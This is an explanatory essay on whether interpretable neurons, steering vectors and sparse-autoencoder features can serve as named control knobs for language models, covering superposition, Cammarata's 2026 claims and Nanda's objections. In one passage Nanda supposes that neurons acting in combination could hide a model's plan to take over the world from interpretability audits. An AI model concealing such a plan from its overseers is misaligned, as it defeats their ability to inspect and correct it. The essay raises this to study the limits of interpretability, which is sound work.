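# Human-readable control knobs for language models: can learned features be named and set in terms people already use?

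## What is a human-readable control knob for a language model?

A human-readable control knob for a language model is a setting inside the model, named in ordinary words such as "formality", that a person can turn up or down to change the text the model produces. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People usually control one through its prompt, which includes the request they type and any standing instructions added by the company running the service. A knob instead changes the numbers the program computes while it processes the text. Researchers call this steering, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines it as controlling a model's output without using prompts.

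A writer might use such a knob to make a stiff draft less formal while keeping the same facts and about the same length. An official who has a model prepare briefings on policy proposals might use one to give more weight to risks. Her request is harder to define. The writer can tell at a glance whether a paragraph is less formal, but the official may not notice if a briefing uses more frightening adjectives and still weighs the options exactly as before.

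### How a model turns text into numbers

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so the list for "it" can take in information about the noun that "it" refers to. The feed-forward part, or MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), works on each token's list separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the latest token's list into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

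An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the model computes while processing a text. Activations change with every text, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Steering normally changes only the activations, so setting the knob back to zero restores the model's original behaviour.

Each of a layer's two parts computes something from the list it receives and adds the result to that list, number by number. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the sum of the original list and the outputs of all the layers so far the residual stream. Layers pass information to one another through this stream, which does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. That makes the stream a natural place for a knob, since an addition at layer 20 goes into the input of every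 later layer. The list has a few hundred numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

The MLP part of a layer consists of neurons, typically four for each number in the stream. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream and applies a simple function to get a single activation value for that token. It then adds a fixed pattern of numbers, scaled by that value, to the stream. Neurons would be convenient knobs because the model already has them, but single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of input, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

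### A concept as a direction

Researchers look for a direction, a fixed pattern across the whole list of numbers in the residual stream, rather than a single number. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with the weights that connect to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no particular reason for the twelfth number, say, to mean anything by itself. A feature is a direction in activation space (the space of all possible lists) that someone proposes as one unit of meaning.

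Suppose the stream held only two numbers, and at some token they were h = (3, 1). Suppose also that researchers had found a formality direction, d = (0.6, 0.8). Both are inventions, but the arithmetic is the same for a list of ten thousand. To read how much formality the activation contains, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products, which mathematicians call taking the dot product:

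3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

To set the knob, add some multiple of d to h:

h′ = h + a·d

The number a is the steering strength. The writer wants less formality, so he chooses a = −2, and the new activation is (3 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (1.8, −0.6). Its formality reading is 1.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.6, exactly 2 lower than before. Because d has length 1 (0.6² + 0.8² = 1), adding a·d always changes the reading by a.

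The effect on another concept depends on the angle between its direction and d. Along a direction at right angles to d, such as (0.8, −0.6), the reading stays at 1.8. If politeness lay along (1, 0), which partly overlaps with formality, its reading would drop from 3 to 1.8, and the writer would lose some politeness without meaning to. A real model probably has many more concepts than its stream has numbers. If so, their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, and some unintended changes of this kind seem hard to avoid.

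Researchers get the direction d in various ways. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) ran 10,000 harmless instructions through a model twice, once plain and once with an added instruction to adopt a style such as pessimism, and computed the direction for the style from the two sets of activations. A direction computed this way, from examples with and without a concept, is called a steering vector.

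All of this depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version looks false, because some language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which has no high end and low end for a knob to run between. The weak version has a good deal of support, including positive findings for sentiment and political perspective, which is encouraging for formality. But a finding for one model, layer, definition of the concept and set of test sentences may not hold when any of these changes, so "the formality direction" is always shorthand for a direction found in one particular setting.

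Adding a·d is guaranteed to move the reading only at the point of the addition. The effect on the text depends on how all the later layers, which are nonlinear, process the altered stream. A direction that separates behaviours well in the activations can therefore steer poorly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports an example from steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on conflicts such as bulleted versus numbered lists. The direction that separated the activations most cleanly raised the score for the intended behaviour from 0.132 to only 0.156, and the model began refusing and repeating itself. A direction that separated the activations less well raised the score to 0.530.

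### What a knob might offer that a prompt does not

A prompt can ask for degrees only in words. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts to be "slightly" or "much" more or less formal, longer, harder to read and so on, and measured the results with fixed formulas. The median error along the requested direction of change was two thirds of the requested amount for Llama 3.1 8B and a little under half for the 70B version. These models date from 2024 and newer ones may well do better, but "slightly" will still be imprecise.

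A steering strength is a number, so the writer can move it from −2 to −3, but one more unit of strength may not add one more unit of informality. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves a result for a simplified model and tests its predictions on eleven real ones. As the strength rises, most words that belong to the target concept first become more probable, then less probable because the model's predictions collapse onto a few tokens. The usable range lies between strengths too small to have an effect and strengths large enough to ruin the text, and it changes with the prompt.

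The units are not standard either. Activations in the residual stream grow steeply from early layers to late ones, so the same a can have a large effect at layer 5 and a small one at layer 25. The method in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) therefore scales the push to the size of the activation at each token. *From Stories to Features* (2026) uses the typical activation size at the layer, so a strength of 0.25 means a quarter of that size in any model. Without such a convention, only the person who built the knob can interpret a setting like "formality at −2".

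The dot product lets a user see the knob's current value. The official could watch the risk reading change from sentence to sentence in the briefing, whether or not she has steered anything. If she instead types "give due weight to the risks" in a prompt, she gets no such reading and can judge whether the model followed the instruction only from the briefing itself.

She could also record the model, layer, direction and strength she used, so that a colleague could rerun the briefing with the risk knob at zero and see what the knob had changed. Saved prompts are records too, and easier to read, but prompts in real use get long. *Antidistillation is Cheap* describes standing instructions that already contain safety rules, task specifications and formatting constraints, so another instruction about style may conflict with the rest. In a prompt that long, it is hard to tell which sentence had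 which effect. A record of the settings doesn't show whether knobs control text better than prompts, which has to be measured.

### Four tests for a knob

A gauge and a record are of little use if the knob's name is wrong or if turning the knob also changes other things. Tests of coverage, label accuracy, effect and isolation distinguish the ways a knob can fail.

Coverage is whether a knob exists for the concept someone wants. Many candidate knobs are dictionary features. A small separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations, and each feature is one entry in it. Nobody picks the entries in advance, so the one a user needs may be missing. Sharkey and colleagues write that, more often than not, no small set of entries captures the concept a practical task calls for. The model may not divide up the subject the way people do,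 the dictionary may be too small, or the text used to learn it may be too narrow. For example, dictionaries learned from general training text mostly lack a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries learned from chats have one. The writer will probably find a feature for formality. The official wants one for the weight that risks receive in a policy judgement, which is much harder to find than a feature for mentions of danger.

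A feature's label is accurate if the feature is active when, and only when, its name would lead a person to expect it. *A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) tested this for something close to the writer's knob. The study used English, Hebrew and Russian sentences in which the same word appears sometimes literally and sometimes as slang (a fire in London, a movie that was "straight fire"), and recorded which dictionary features of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, were active on the slang. When one feature was active, the word was slang 96.6% of the time, but the feature was active on only 24% of the slang tokens. Other features caught more than 85% of the slang but had many more false alarms. If the first feature were labeled "slang", a user could trust it when it was active but could not assume that a word was literal when it was inactive.

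Turning a knob should have the effect on the text that a person would expect from its name. Kialy and colleagues averaged ten features shared by the three languages into a single direction and added it at layer 20, with strengths from −150 (more formal) to 100 (more informal). Another model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the formality of the completions. In English, the correlation between strength and formality was −0.51. Formality therefore tended to fall as strength increased, but strength accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings (0.51 squared), and the ratings agreed only moderately with human ones, at a correlation of 0.62. The writer could rely on this knob to shift the overall formality of a text, but not the formality of any particular sentence.

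The official has more reason to worry about effect. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tested a direction in Gemma 3 4B, a smaller Google model, that separates gains and losses already realised from those that exist only on paper. Pushing along that direction while the model chose how much to wager gave weak control over the wagers, which shows that a direction can track a concept relevant to risk-taking and still have little effect on a decision about risk.

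Isolation is whether the rest of the output stays the same when the knob is turned. Across the nine languages that Kialy and colleagues steered, about 10% of completions switched to another language, usually English, which a user wouldn't expect from the label "informal". Prompts have side effects too. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B for text that was harder to read, without mentioning formality, the text also tended to become more formal. A knob can therefore be useful despite its side effects, but someone has to measure them.

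That measurement is difficult because "the rest of the output" has no natural boundary. *From Stories to Features* steered 1,035 pairs of opposed features and scored each answer on expression of the concept, relevance to the prompt and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, an average that falls to zero if any one of them does. This guards against knobs that produce gibberish on the right theme, but it would not catch a deadline missing from the writer's draft, or a briefing that gave the risks more weight only because it left out the benefits.

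## Can single neurons serve as the knobs?

A single neuron already has the parts of a knob. Its activation provides a reading, and its direction is the fixed vector d that it adds to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Raising the activation by 2 therefore has the same effect as adding 2·d to the stream. These directions are in the model's own weights, so researchers can find them without a second network or example sentences.

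Naming neurons is harder. For about six years, most researchers in the field believed that a typical neuron represents a mix of unrelated things, so they looked for other units to name. Two publications from 2026 challenged that belief, one by counting how many neurons a model needs for a task and the other by re-examining what neurons respond to.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The standard example of a jumbled neuron comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others published a study of its circuits, small groups of connected neurons that do a job together. Some neurons had an obvious meaning, such as those that detect curves, but neuron 4e:55 responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*). Researchers call such a neuron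 polysemantic, and one that responds to a single kind of input monosemantic. Turning 4e:55 down to make the model overlook cars would presumably also make it worse at recognising cats.

Language models looked no better. In 2023 Cammarata, then at OpenAI, started a project to label the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Another model wrote a short label for each neuron, and each label was scored by how well it could be used to predict the neuron's activations. About 5,200 neurons (1.7%) got a label that scored well. A low score can mean that the neuron has no single meaning or that the labelling model missed it. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the result strengthened the belief that models use the same neuron for unrelated ideas.

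### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* gives the usual reasoning, which is that the world contains far more concepts than a model has neurons, so the model compresses many concepts into each neuron. This causes little interference if the concepts rarely appear together. For example, a model that used the same neurons for knitting patterns and maritime law would seldom have to process both at the same token.

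The smallest example has three features and two neurons. Spread the features evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0)

f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number in each pair is the activation of neuron 1 when that feature is fully present, and the second is the activation of neuron 2. Neuron 1 goes up for f₁ and down for the other two. Neuron 2 does not change for f₁, goes up for f₂, and goes down for f₃. Neither neuron has a single meaning, although each of the three features is well defined.

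To read a feature back, take the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction, and treat any negative result as zero.

| Features present | Neurons 1 and 2 | Dot products with f₁, f₂, f₃ | Negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| f₁ and f₂ | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| f₁, with f₂ at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
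| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is present, the output is exactly right. When two are present at full strength, the output has the right features at half their size. If one is at full strength and the other is weak, the weak one disappears. If all three are present, they cancel and leave no trace. Researchers call this interference.

The problem gets worse when more features share the same neurons. If five features share the same two neurons, their directions can be spaced 72 degrees apart. When two features with one other between them are active, their sum points exactly along the one in between, with a strength of 0.62. That feature then has the largest reading even though it is absent.

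The two neurons make poor knobs because each one changes more than one feature. Raising neuron 1 by 1 raises the reading for f₁ by 1 and lowers the readings for f₂ and f₃ by 0.5 each. Raising neuron 2 by 1 raises f₂ by 0.87 and lowers f₃ by the same amount. A knob for f₂ has to move both neurons together, along the direction of f₂. That knob can be named accurately, but raising f₂ by 1 with it still lowers f₁ and f₃ by 0.5 each, because the directions overlap. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, two features can overlap far less than they do here, so the side effects on any one feature may be slight.

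### Jumbled neurons without superposition

If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, the observation that many neurons seem to be active on several unrelated concepts. Superposition is one possible explanation for that observation, though many people took polysemantic neurons as evidence of superposition.

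Neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one feature, even when a layer has no more features than neurons. Suppose two neurons represent only two features, f₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and f₂ = (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features because the features lie diagonally across them. But the two directions are at right angles, so anyone who knows them can read both features exactly, even when both are present.

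Alternatively, the neuron may represent a single concept that the observer doesn't know. A commenter on the same post imagines a unit whose activation rises when a system gets warmer and when two separated gases mix. A physicist would recognize both as increases in entropy, but someone who had never heard of entropy would think the unit had two unrelated meanings.

The remedy depends on why a neuron is hard to name. If the cause is superposition, studying a single neuron will not produce a good name for it, and the useful knobs are directions that run across many neurons. If features lie at an angle to the neuron axes, the knobs are again directions, but they need not interfere with one another. If the observer lacks the concept, the neuron may work well as a knob despite its bad label.

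### How many neurons does a verb need?

After 2023, most researchers acted as if the first explanation were true. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find dictionary features and traced circuits through those features instead of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, checked whether this change was necessary.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement. Given the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", the model, Llama 3.1 8B, should rate "are" as more likely than "is". Harder versions put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Each sentence has a partner whose subject differs in number ("The parent"). For each sentence type, the researchers used 300 pairs to find the neurons that matter for agreement and 40 more to test them.

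They tested a candidate circuit by holding every unit outside it at its average activation, so that only the circuit could still respond to the particular sentence. If m is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with nothing working) / (m for the whole model − m with nothing working)

A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 accounts for the model's whole preference. The researchers also ran the reverse test, holding the circuit's units at their average values to see whether the preference disappeared. A circuit is sparser if it needs fewer units to pass both tests.

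Neurons did badly in earlier comparisons partly because of where people measured them. An MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B computes 14,336 neuron activations, then multiplies them by a weight matrix, the down-projection, to get the 4,096 numbers it adds to the residual stream. Earlier work treated those 4,096 numbers as the neurons. Each is a weighted sum of every neuron in the layer, so it would mix many meanings even if every neuron had one clean meaning. When Arora and colleagues measured before the down-projection, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

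They suggest that applying the model's nonlinear function to each neuron's value separately encourages features to line up with individual neurons during training. The residual stream has no such step, so, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, one could rotate it without changing the model's behaviour.

SAE features were still somewhat sparser. The rest of the gap came from how the researchers ranked neurons by their influence on the verb. The usual method estimates each neuron's influence at a series of steps between the two sentences of a pair, and the estimates are noisy. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which freezes the model's nonlinear parts at their current values so that a single calculation gives every neuron's influence. They used the frozen model only to choose neurons and ran the tests on the original. About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were then enough for near-perfect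 scores, and neurons were as sparse as the SAE features trained on the same layers' outputs.

This is strong evidence that neurons are more useful units than people had thought, at least for this task. It doesn't yet show that they can be named. A circuit can be small even if nobody can describe a single neuron in it, and 200 neurons is a lot of knobs for one choice of verb. Arora and colleagues list as a limitation that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

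### From Dallas to Austin

In their second experiment, the researchers put names to groups of neurons. They gave the instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, and it does so without writing down the middle step. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had a large influence on the answer. An earlier project had automatically generated descriptions of every neuron in this model, and the researchers used them to pick out 23 neurons and sort them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". A team at Anthropic had found the same six groups in 2025, in a different model and with a different kind of learned feature, which makes it less likely that the groups are an accident of the method.

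Then they steered each group by multiplying its activations by a factor α. At α = 1 nothing changes, at 0 the neurons are off, and negative values flip the sign of their activations. They chose one value between −4 and 4 for each group. Five of the six groups, all but "state", changed the model's top answer in the way their names suggest. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but that of another state.

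Adjusting just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in a majority of the 50 questions. The researchers varied the α of this neuron (neuron 8,079 in layer 23, on the negative side of its activation) from 0 to 2 on every question.

That result is very close to a single-neuron knob, but it has limits. The researchers selected the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, so the result doesn't show that the other 234 have sensible names. The automatic description of the featured neuron is 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. A user can learn from this where the neuron is active, but not that turning it down will make the model name states. Multiplying by α also has no effect on a neuron whose activation is zero, so a writer could not use it to bring formality into a draft where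 the formality neuron was inactive. The writer would have to set the activation to a chosen value instead. Whether doing this to the state-capitals neuron would make the model bring up capitals in an unrelated text is a separate question.

A smaller project, *do we need sparsity afterall*, posted on the forum LessWrong, points the same way. Its author spent about 20 hours changing raw neuron activations in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The effects were large and held up against random controls. The author is reasonably confident that such models contain small sets of neurons that a behaviour depends on, but less confident that people can say in general what those neurons mean.

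### The V shape

The other challenge came from Cammarata, who contributed to both of the older findings and now works at Goodfire, an American company that studies the internals of AI models. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, argues that he and most of the field misread the evidence.

He began with neuron 4e:55. In a passage of the essay quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, he describes reopening the grid of cat and car images that he had seen hundreds of times and asking, for once, what one thing they might have in common. He answered that it was a V shape, because a cat's face is pointed and so is the front of a car seen at an angle.

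This description also predicts how 4e:55 responds to other images. The neuron is active on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, which the label "cats and cars" would not predict, as well as on fox faces and V-shaped flames. Round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it is inactive on the face of a dobermann and the shell of a snail. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has over a hundred similar neurons, each detecting one pose across cars, dogs and other objects.

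He has since qualified the claim. According to *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, he clarified in a revision of 30 October that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This leaves some room for the old reading. "V shape" would be a complete description if every V of the same sharpness activated the neuron equally, but if cats and cars activate it more than an equally pointed flame does, the label needs to include cats and cars as well as the V shape.

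Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts by detecting one thing and then comes to detect related things as well. One language-model neuron detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. In another model, he found a neuron active mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali and found "pr" words in both.

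Under recursive generalization, things share a neuron because the network treats them as similar, whereas under superposition, unrelated things share a neuron because they rarely occur together. Cammarata thinks recursive generalization explains nearly all cases. Mowshowitz considers this the boldest part of the essay and expects others to dispute it. He thinks most readers have concluded only that more neurons have one central concept than they used to think.

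Looking for a hidden common thread is risky because people are good at finding one in anything. Hyperdimensional illustrates Cammarata's method with an invented neuron that is active for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. The solution is that Italy makes all of them, but several other answers might be just as satisfying. Before relying on this one, a researcher would want to check that the neuron responds to Italian espresso machines and not to German sports cars. The V-shape label has passed a check of this kind. Running the same check on thousands of neurons would be much more informative. The technical details are due in a companion paper that had not appeared when the essay came out.

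### From 1.7% to 90%

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata looked at neuron poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. He estimates that about 90% have a single main job, though many of these also have minor offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he cannot yet explain the remaining 2 to 4%. He says results are similar in much larger models, with up to trillions of parameters. He also went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

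As Mowshowitz points out, these figures are not comparable with the 1.7% figure from 2023, so they do not show that interpretability has improved fiftyfold.

| Audit | What it counted | What a unit needed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | all 307,200 neurons | a written label that predicts its activations well | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 neurons drawn at random | one main meaning | about 70% |
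| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | neuron poles | one main job, small related offshoots allowed | about 90% |

The first two rows concern the same model, whose neurons have not changed since 2019. Chance in the sampling can't explain the difference either, since a random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points. So the whole rise from 1.7% to 70% comes from better tools and a different standard. Better tools surely account for some of it, because the language models that write labels have improved a great deal since 2023. But the standard also became easier to meet. For example, a person can reasonably say that the "iy" neuron has one main function with an offshoot. But the label "the letters iy" would fail to predict the activations on "do it yourself", and under the 2023 rules it would lose points for every one of them. This neuron could therefore pass the newer standard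 and fail the 2023 one, even if both audits found that it does the same thing.

The unit also changes in the last row. A neuron in GPT-2 XL hardly goes below zero, so only one side is worth describing. Newer models such as Qwen3-32B compute each neuron's value as the product of two terms, which can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The audit treats these two sides, or poles, separately, which is reasonable but raises the count. In the example with three features at 120 degrees, neither of the two neurons has a single meaning, but three of their four poles respond to exactly one feature (neuron 1 going up, neuron 2 going up, and neuron 2 going down). A layer like this, built entirely on superposition, would score 75% by pole and 0% by neuron. Real layers are much bigger and the figure would differ, but a high share of clean poles does not rule out superposition.

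Head Topics also notes that the Qwen3-32B figures depend on the thresholds chosen, presumably including the size below which an offshoot no longer counts as a second function.

### Nanda's objections

Some of the first reactions were euphoric, and one OpenAI employee called the essay possibly a major moment in scientific history. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture, IBTimes UK reports. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

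Cammarata defends the looser definition in the essay. He would still count a neuron with two or three meanings as a single unit whose meanings belong together. He argues that combining them probably caused the network no difficulty, because the meanings are similar within the network. He adds that when an observer calls a neuron polysemantic, the reason is often that the observer has not yet found a good explanation, more than anything about the neuron itself.

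Nanda seems to have the stronger argument unless there is an independent test for "similar from the network's point of view." If the only evidence that a network treats cats and cars as similar is that they share a neuron, then no neuron could ever count as polysemantic. But one could test for similarity by checking whether later layers use the neuron's output for the same purpose in both cases, or whether the two inputs also have similar activations elsewhere in the network. The similarity claimed for the "pr" neuron is well supported even without experiments, since anyone can check the link between the Bengali words and the English ones.

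He also doubts that researchers can guarantee a complete picture, even if they can say something true about what each neuron does, because neurons can act in combination. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The three-feature example has a harmless version of this problem. When neuron 1 goes down, the cause may be f₂ or f₃, and only the activation of neuron 2 shows which. Checking every combination is infeasible. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, which gives about 3.3 million poles and more than five trillion pairs of poles.

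Cammarata is more hopeful because he thinks that explanations constrain one another, as the words in a crossword do. Understanding one neuron narrows down what its neighbours can mean, so the whole network may be easier to understand than a selected part. The results of Arora and colleagues give him some support, since a few hundred neurons were enough to account for a particular behaviour and nobody had to go through all the pairs. But they chose that behaviour in advance. Nanda worries about behaviour that nobody has thought to look for, and finding a small circuit for verbs does little to address that worry. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and its most optimistic conclusions highly speculative.

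This second objection matters less for knobs than for safety. A writer who wants a less formal draft needs a neuron whose effect matches its name, but does not need a guarantee about everything else in the model.

### A neuron with offshoots as a knob

Suppose that Cammarata's counts hold up and nine poles in ten have one main job. How good would they be as knobs?

Single neurons might be decent gauges. The label would usually be right when the neuron is strongly active, and in most texts the reader could tell from the context whether an offshoot was responsible. Weak activations are less reliable, since Mowshowitz's summary of the claim allows for other uses at low levels. The audit gives the share of poles with one main job, but a user would also need to know what share of a pole's activity that job accounts for. A pole could pass the audit even if offshoots accounted for a good part of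 its active tokens.

Setting the neuron is riskier than reading it. A neuron adds the same pattern to the residual stream regardless of what activated it, so a user who turns up the "iy" neuron can't ask for the spelling without the home improvement. The result will depend on the rest of the text and on the later layers. The side effects also depend on whether Cammarata is right about why meanings share a neuron. If the secondary meanings are related to the main one, the side effects will tend to be related too, and a writer who gets "do it yourself" along with "diy" may not notice. If the meanings are unrelated, the side effects could be anything.

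The division into poles is also a problem because a formality knob should run from informal to formal through a neutral middle. A neuron's two poles have separate functions, and the audit contains no evidence that they are usually opposites. Turning a formality neuron down past zero may therefore turn up something else entirely. In practice, a writer can use the neuron to make a text more formal or to remove whatever formality it was contributing, but needs another neuron to make the text informal.

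Naming is another difficulty, because most neuron labels describe what the neuron responds to rather than its effect. The capital-city neuron that Arora and colleagues studied had a strong, predictable effect that its description did not mention. Cammarata has come to think of neurons as something like gates, so that it is better to ask "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out". Labels that answered this question would suit a control panel much better than the present ones.

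The main problem may be that neurons are too specific. Cammarata's example of a common type is a neuron that tracks the sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. He says that larger models learn narrower neurons, which makes each one easier to recognise but less likely to be the knob that someone wants. He expects this for deception, which he calls a useful first frame for something that probably has a finer structure underneath. The official who wants more weight on risks is likely to have the same problem, as is the writer, to a lesser degree. The model may have one neuron for stiff apologies and another for legal boilerplate, each accurately labelled, but none for formality in general. To change the tone of a whole draft, the writer would have to set many neurons at once in the right proportions. Fixed proportions across neurons define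 a direction, so he would again be using a direction rather than single neurons.

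## Do sparse dictionary features divide a model's activity into human concepts?

To set many neurons at once, a user would need to know the right proportions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such proportions for thousands of directions. But it is trained only to rebuild the model's activations accurately using few directions at a time. This training doesn't depend on what people find meaningful, so researchers have to check afterwards whether the directions match human concepts.

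In the 1990s, neuroscientists used sparse dictionary methods to split photographs into sums of a few basic patterns, and the results surprisingly resembled the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Such methods usually ran a separate search for every new input, which is too slow for the activations of a modern language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns to split each input in one step.

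### What the encoder and decoder do

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation h, such as the list in the residual stream at one token, and turns it into a longer list z with one number for each dictionary entry. In the form that *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives,

z = ReLU(W_e(h − b) + b_e)

The encoder first subtracts b, a learned offset, from the activation. Each row of the matrix W_e is a direction, and the encoder takes the dot product of the result with each row. It then adds b_e, which has one learned number per entry, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. If b_e is −0.2 for an entry, that entry stays inactive until its dot product exceeds 0.2.

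The decoder rebuilds the activation from z:

ĥ = W_d z + b

Each column of W_d is the direction of one dictionary feature, and a user who wants to turn that feature up adds this direction to the stream. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first part is the squared distance between the original activation and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty. A larger λ gives fewer active entries but a worse copy. The columns of W_d normally have length 1, because otherwise an SAE could avoid the penalty with tiny values of z and very long columns.

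The two neurons that store three features at 120 degrees show what the penalty does. The features were f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If only one feature is present at a time, a dictionary of the four neuron poles and a dictionary of the three features both rebuild every activation perfectly. Reconstruction error therefore can't distinguish them, but their penalties differ.

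| Feature present | Active entries, pole dictionary | Sum | Active entries, feature dictionary | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | neuron 1 up: 1 | 1 | f₁: 1 | 1 |
| f₂ | neuron 1 down: 0.5; neuron 2 up: 0.87 | 1.37 | f₂: 1 | 1 |
| f₃ | neuron 1 down: 0.5; neuron 2 down: 0.87 | 1.37 | f₃: 1 | 1 |

No other dictionary can do better here, because rebuilding h from unit-length entries is like walking from zero to h. The shortest walk is a straight line, which requires an entry that points in exactly the same direction as h.

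If the rows of W_e are the three features and both offsets are zero, the encoder turns the activation (−0.5, 0.87) into the dot products −0.5, 1 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving (0, 1, 0), and the decoder returns 1 × f₂, the original activation. The SAE reconstructs f₁ and f₃ in the same way, so it recovers three features from two neurons.

The result depends on the features appearing separately. If f₁ and f₂ always appeared together, the activations would contain only their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and one entry for that sum would have a penalty of 1, compared with 2 for two separate entries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that, in general, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together without further assumptions. If formality and politeness almost always appeared together in the training text, the writer would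 probably find one knob for both.

The penalty also shrinks the values it leaves active. With λ = 0.2, the best z for a fully present feature is 0.9, which minimises (1 − z)² + 0.2z. Two newer designs limit the number of active entries more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest values at each token, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers* (2025) explains. A JumpReLU SAE has a threshold for each entry and leaves values above it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.3, a dot product of 0.2 becomes 0 and one of 0.8 stays at 0.8. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result as close to an on-off switch.

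The dictionaries studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) had up to about 262,000 entries, of which fewer than 60 were active at a time.

### Are the features clearer than neurons?

In 2023, two groups compared dictionary features with a language model's neurons. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had a person rate both without knowing which was which, and the features were much easier to interpret. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, working separately, also found sparse autoencoder (SAE) features very interpretable. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) adds that the strongest activations were especially interpretable.

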